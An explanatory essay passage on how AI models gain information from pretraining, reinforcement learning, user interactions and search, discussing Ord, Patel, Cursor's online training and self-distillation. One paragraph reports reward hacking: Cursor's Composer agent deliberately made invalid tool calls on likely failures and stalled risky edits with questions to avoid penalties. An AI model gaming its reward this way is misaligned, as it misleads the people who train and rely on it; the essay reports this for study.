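Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. He measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model can compare its prediction with the correct token at every step, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of the training. In RLVR, a model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

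information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In RLVR, the pass/fail result of an attempt provides 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time and 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Over an answer of 10,000 tokens, pretraining would provide about 30,000 bits and RLVR at most one. Ord thinks that training on tasks that take a person hours could need a million tokens per attempt, which would make the ratio of pretraining bits to RLVR bits about 3 million to one.

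One stage of Qwen3's training used fewer than 4,000 questions. If the model made eight attempts at each of 4,000 questions and wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would write 320 million tokens and receive at most 32,000 bits of information, one per attempt. At 3 bits per token, six average web pages provide about the same amount of information.

These figures are upper limits, as Ord stresses, and the one for pretraining is probably too high. For a model like the largest Llama 3, Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 constants imply that further learning could reduce the loss by at most 0.13 nats, or about 0.19 bits, per token. Using this figure makes the gap about 16 times smaller, but pretraining still provides about 1,900 times as much information as RLVR with 10,000-token answers.

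Information also differs in value. Ord himself points out that it is worth knowing whether a program works, but mostly not worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A developer can also give partial credit, such as one point for each test a program passes, though Ord doubts that this would add more than a few useful bits per attempt.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel thinks the small amount of information from RLVR may be an advantage, because RLVR changes only what affects the result and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge alone. This fits the evidence on reliability, since a model that already knows several ways to approach a problem needs very few bits to learn which one works best, but many more to learn a new subject. On this reading, Ord's figures show that RLVR can't replace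 pretraining as a source of broad knowledge, not that RLVR is weak.

Laboratories may also avoid the worst case, in which a model writes a million tokens for each bit of information it learns. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in Interconnects in 2025, Nathan Lambert estimated that models wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer during training, and that harder tasks would need 1 million to 100 million. He thought products such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which can write millions of tokens for one query, had mostly learned separate skills, such as searching and using tools, which developers then combined by letting the model run for longer. If he is right and the skills combine well, a laboratory can get a model to do long tasks without training it on answers that long.

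### Skills that a model can't practise

A model can learn from attempts that each provide little information if it can make thousands of them. Dwarkesh Patel argues in the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay that being able to repeat a task is therefore as important as having a reliable way to check the result. A developer can copy a code repository a thousand times and have a thousand agents try to repair the same fault. The agents all start from the same point, so any difference in the results comes from what they did.

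His main example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and programs through the screen as a person would. Success is often easy to check, for example by whether an order went through, but he observes that models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at programming. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. A laboratory can build copies of Amazon, Gmail or Slack instead, but that takes a lot of work.

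The example doesn't isolate the effect of repeatability very well, because Patel himself mentions other obstacles. Pretraining includes much less good material on screens than on code, and an hour of video takes about a million tokens, which quickly fills the amount a model can consider at once. He also gives no scores for computer use, so it's hard to judge how far behind it is. He expects rapid improvement once models can build accurate copies of applications themselves. If computer use caught up after laboratories had better copies to practise on, without any new recordings of people at work, lack of practice would probably have been the main obstacle. If it didn't, the missing pretraining data would be the more likely explanation.

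For many other skills, nobody can build a copy for the model to practice on. A lawyer argues a case once, in front of a particular judge, and nobody can replay the trial with a different opening statement. The same is true of running a business or an election campaign. Interconnects similarly argues that the harder the problem, the fewer chances a model has to attempt it many times or in parallel. Targeted practice leaves the most room for web text in these fields, because models still have to rely mostly on what people have written. But the web tends to record the results and not the decisions behind them.

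### Whether practice in one field helps in another

Laboratories could avoid this problem if practice on repeatable tasks taught models general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. Patel says their main bet is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will also be good at politics or business. He considers this an open question.

Ord is sceptical that targeted training gives a model broad abilities. DeepMind hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but training on one game usually made it worse at another. The company's Go program was far better than any person at Go, yet couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covered a much wider range of subjects, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, and each new GPT model up to GPT-4 had abilities that OpenAI hadn't expected. Ord predicts fewer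 such surprises as laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning. However, the Atari and Go systems had no pretraining, and a language model starts with far more knowledge that it could apply to a new field.

There is good evidence that training transfers to closely related problems. In the circuit experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues tested their model on a rule that it had never needed in training: if part of a circuit checks whether something differs from itself, the answer is always no, so that part can be removed. The model applied the rule correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, but it had practised other rules with a similar structure.

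The model that Yue and colleagues trained on competition problems also improved on a different set of mathematics problems, from 34.5 to 76.3 per cent on the first attempt. Some of that gain may come from how the model presents its answers. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the checker was less strict about where the answer appeared, and they suspect that brief RLVR partly teaches a model to put its answer in the expected form. Learning this would help on any test with the same format, but such a gain is little evidence that the training would help with law or medicine.

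The evidence is weaker on how well training transfers to tasks less like those in training. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models can do worse when they have to handle more text at once than they did in training. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, but says he may be reading too much into it. But Jiang reports in *The Era of Exploration*, as what he calls a preliminary result, that a fairly small number of environments was enough to train an agent that could explore and make decisions in quite unfamiliar ones.

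A faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index could reflect general improvement, or large gains in the subjects that developers chose to train on and much smaller gains elsewhere. The index can't show which, because mathematics and programming are among the subjects that benchmarks test most and laboratories train on most. To find out, a laboratory could train one base model with RLVR on mathematics and programming only, and test it before and after on contract law or nursing, with the same limit on answer length.

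The result would also show how much targeted data laboratories need. If practice transfers well, a few thousand good environments might improve a model at almost everything. If it doesn't, someone has to build tasks for each field, and models will improve in the remaining fields only as fast as pretraining improves them. Jiang suspects that choosing environments will resemble choosing pretraining text, because developers will need a great many and will find it hard to explain why training on one helps with another.

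## Whether more users and connections speed progress

AI laboratories cannot simulate a court case or a business for training, but people now bring real cases and business problems to chatbots every day. If laboratories could train models on those conversations, more users would mean more training data even if the public web stopped growing. New web pages can also help without training, because a model with a search tool can read them when answering a question.

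### What people reveal when they use a model

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's keynote notes in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). About a year later, it had 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of ChatGPT users therefore grew by about 50 per cent in the latest year, compared with about 3 per cent for internet users. It can't keep growing this fast for long, since 1.2 billion is already nearly a fifth of everyone online.

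Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is about 22 trillion a day, whereas the indexed web gains about 15 trillion a year if it grows by 3 per cent. Much of the API's text is repetitive, because an agent may reread the same files at every step, and the models write a good deal of it. Even so, laboratories clearly have plenty of text from the use of their models.

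The most valuable part is probably how people react. Most forum threads don't show whether a fix worked, but a programmer using an AI coding tool shows this within seconds by keeping the suggested line, deleting it or pasting in a new error message. Usage data also includes tasks that people would never post about, such as reconciling a company's accounts.

### Cursor's online training

The clearest example of learning from use is Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day.

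Cursor trains the model with a reward based on what programmers do. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then

expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

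This calculation works only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before it can take the next training step. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. Jain says most other developers instead train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The main gain was fewer interruptions from bad suggestions. That makes the model a better product, but it is weak evidence that the model became better at programming.

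Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a five-hour cycle that uses billions of tokens from user interactions. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These are modest gains for so much data, and simulated environments remained the main way to train coding models. The advantage of training on real use is that it includes users, who are much harder to simulate than a computer.

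Real users don't prevent reward hacking either. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and changed the reward.

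### Patel's case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argues in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning from deployment that laboratories throw away their most valuable data. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for customers, which does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet a model can learn only through real use how a particular organisation works, what people there want from it and which mistakes it tends to make.

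By 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and Anthropic had begun to ask its consumer users for similar permission, so "throw away" is a little too strong for consumer chats. But neither company trained on business customers' data by default. Business customers do much of the specialised work, and they provided more than 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026.

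The reader who objected to Depue's plan for buying companies' data expects most large companies to insist on zero data retention, under which the supplier doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers and so can't train on them. The reader thinks many would change supplier if they suspected a laboratory of trying to get around this. Depue would like laboratories to persuade important companies to stop deleting their records, even before anyone has agreed to buy the records. Some new products make retention less likely. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a service called Private Intelligence in September, which runs safety checks without storing the customer's content.

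Permission to train on users' data would not improve sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. Cursor's Tab model uses hundreds of millions of requests to learn the same thing for everyone, which is what edits people accept. Patel notes that no one has yet released a model that learns different things for different users in this way. A week with one accountant might teach a trainee a lot, but it contains too few examples to train a model by ordinary methods.

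Models learn much faster from text in their context, which is everything they can take into account at once, such as the current conversation and any attached files. Some researchers therefore think that training on use is unnecessary, because a long enough context could hold six months of work. Patel objects that this takes too much memory. He estimates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the model itself. Training, by comparison, stores less than a tenth of a bit per token. Patel would therefore like to move what a model has learned in its context into its parameters.

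### Training on a user's reply

On-policy self-distillation is one proposed way to do this. In ordinary distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model, called the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its context. "On-policy" means the model trains on answers it wrote itself.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied the idea to chats. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that the answer should have been only yes or no. The training program then does the following:

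1. It gives the model the original question together with the complaint.
2. It calculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known about the complaint.
3. It compares this with the token's original probability.
4. It makes tokens that became more probable more likely in future, and the others less likely.

The comparison in the third step is

signal = log p(token, with the reply) − log p(token, without the reply)

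After the complaint, "yes" is still a good answer but the extra words are not, so the extra words get a negative signal. If the user had changed the subject to 27 × 4, the two probabilities would have been almost the same and the model would hardly have changed. No one has to write a test or grade the answer. The model also gets feedback on every token, while RLVR gives one result per answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because the users gave some sort of feedback. They repeated the test on one model, Qwen3-8B, with 14,000 conversations chosen at random:

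| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, and most nearly disappeared when the conversations were chosen at random. The selected conversations were about 3 per cent of the full collection, so choosing the right data mattered here too. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and code.

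The experiment may understate what a laboratory could achieve with its own users. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the Qwen models learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that correcting for this exactly would require probabilities that such logs don't contain.

The method needed very little data when the feedback was about style. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85 per cent of comparisons. Another language model played the user and judged the answers, so the test involved no real people. The result suggests that a model can adapt to one person without millions of examples, at least in how it writes.

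In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used expert demonstrations instead of users' replies to teach one model three skills in sequence: using software tools, answering chemistry questions and answering medical questions. The model kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way to copy the demonstrations lost them. The advantage remained when the models had up to 128 attempts at each problem, so self-distillation probably did more than make the model reliable at things it could already do.

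Self-distillation needs a model that is already good at learning from its context. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary training, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary training. The trained model sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had no text, because it had learned the phrase from its teacher.

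Customers' feedback is less trustworthy than experts' demonstrations. According to *iSDFT* (2026), the standard method treats the teacher's prediction as the complete solution, not just as a sign of which way to improve. If a customer wrongly "corrects" a tax calculation and the teacher's prediction follows the correction, the model learns the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell honest feedback from attempted manipulation, and that users could gradually push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

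Patel also suggests a more speculative remedy, which he calls dreaming. A model would build a simulation of the work it had seen and practise in it, so it would learn more from a little real experience. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of play in a new game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for just as long, but it played dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one. If dreaming worked for office jobs, laboratories would need less data from users and much more compute.

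### Looking things up

A model with a search tool writes a query, reads some of the pages it finds and uses them to answer. It can use a page on the day the page appears, because this doesn't require changing the model's parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much the right page can help a model, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model answered none of the questions about the disasters correctly on its own, but got 91 per cent completely right with the relevant article in its context. Further pretraining on the same articles raised the score from zero to only 9 per cent, while self-distillation raised it to 89 per cent. A model can therefore learn new facts almost as well as it can look them up if the training method is good enough.

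The experiment supplied the right article every time. A real search tool will sometimes find an outdated page or nothing, so 91 per cent is roughly an upper limit for this model, and users should expect a lower figure.

New text had a very different effect in this case than it does in pretraining. In the earlier worked example, adding 450 billion tokens lowered a large model's loss by less than 0.001. Here, 200,000 tokens took a model from no correct answers to nearly all of them, because the questions were about the text in those tokens. New pages may add hardly anything to a model's general ability and still be the only way for it to answer questions about recent events, such as an earthquake last week.

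The growth of the web therefore matters more for search than for pretraining, and a few pages can matter a lot. Search may also reach text that publishers don't let laboratories train on. People seem to find it useful, as OpenAI reported in early 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year.

However, search makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. Many benchmarks are online with their answers, and a model that finds the answer doesn't have to solve the problem. Another of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Their model chose the right software tool in 42 per cent of cases on its own and in 100 per cent when they showed it a correct response to the same request. They did this to create a good teacher, but a search tool that found a benchmark's answers could raise a score in the same way without improving the model.

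Blocking the sites that host a benchmark helps only until someone copies the answers elsewhere. A fair comparison of a model with and without search would use new questions whose answers aren't posted anywhere. Testers would also check which pages the model had opened, to see whether it had worked out an answer from several sources or just copied it.

### Better products or faster progress

The evidence so far shows that use and search make finished models more useful, but nobody has shown that they make models improve faster from one year to the next. Cursor's figures compare one version of a model with another. To show an effect on the rate of progress, Cursor would have to find that the gains continued over successive rounds, or that doubling the number of users produced faster gains with the same compute.

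Search is even less likely to change the rate of progress, because adding the same ten points to every year's model leaves the yearly improvement unchanged. Search would speed up progress only if the gain from it grew each year, or if models with search helped researchers develop the next generation sooner.

A comparison between companies also suggests that the number of users doesn't determine how fast AI improves. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about a thirtieth of ChatGPT's weekly users, yet Depue considers Anthropic significantly ahead in cybersecurity and attributes much of that lead to carefully targeted data. The two counts aren't equivalent, since one business customer may have thousands of employees using the model, and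 a programmer's corrections probably teach a model more than a casual chat does. So the comparison is evidence against judging progress by the number of users, but weaker evidence about the value of learning from the right ones.

Users contribute to AI progress by helping to pay for it. Mediasat reports that OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter and that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. The company can spend part of that money on chips and targeted data, even if it never trains on users' conversations.

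Patel expects learning from deployment to become the main way models improve by the end of 2027. In his scenario, a model works alongside someone for a week, the person gives it a thumbs up or down, and training adds what the model learned to the parameters that all users share. If this happens, laboratories with permission to learn from skilled users should pull ahead of rivals with similar compute and environments, and their models should keep improving between major releases.
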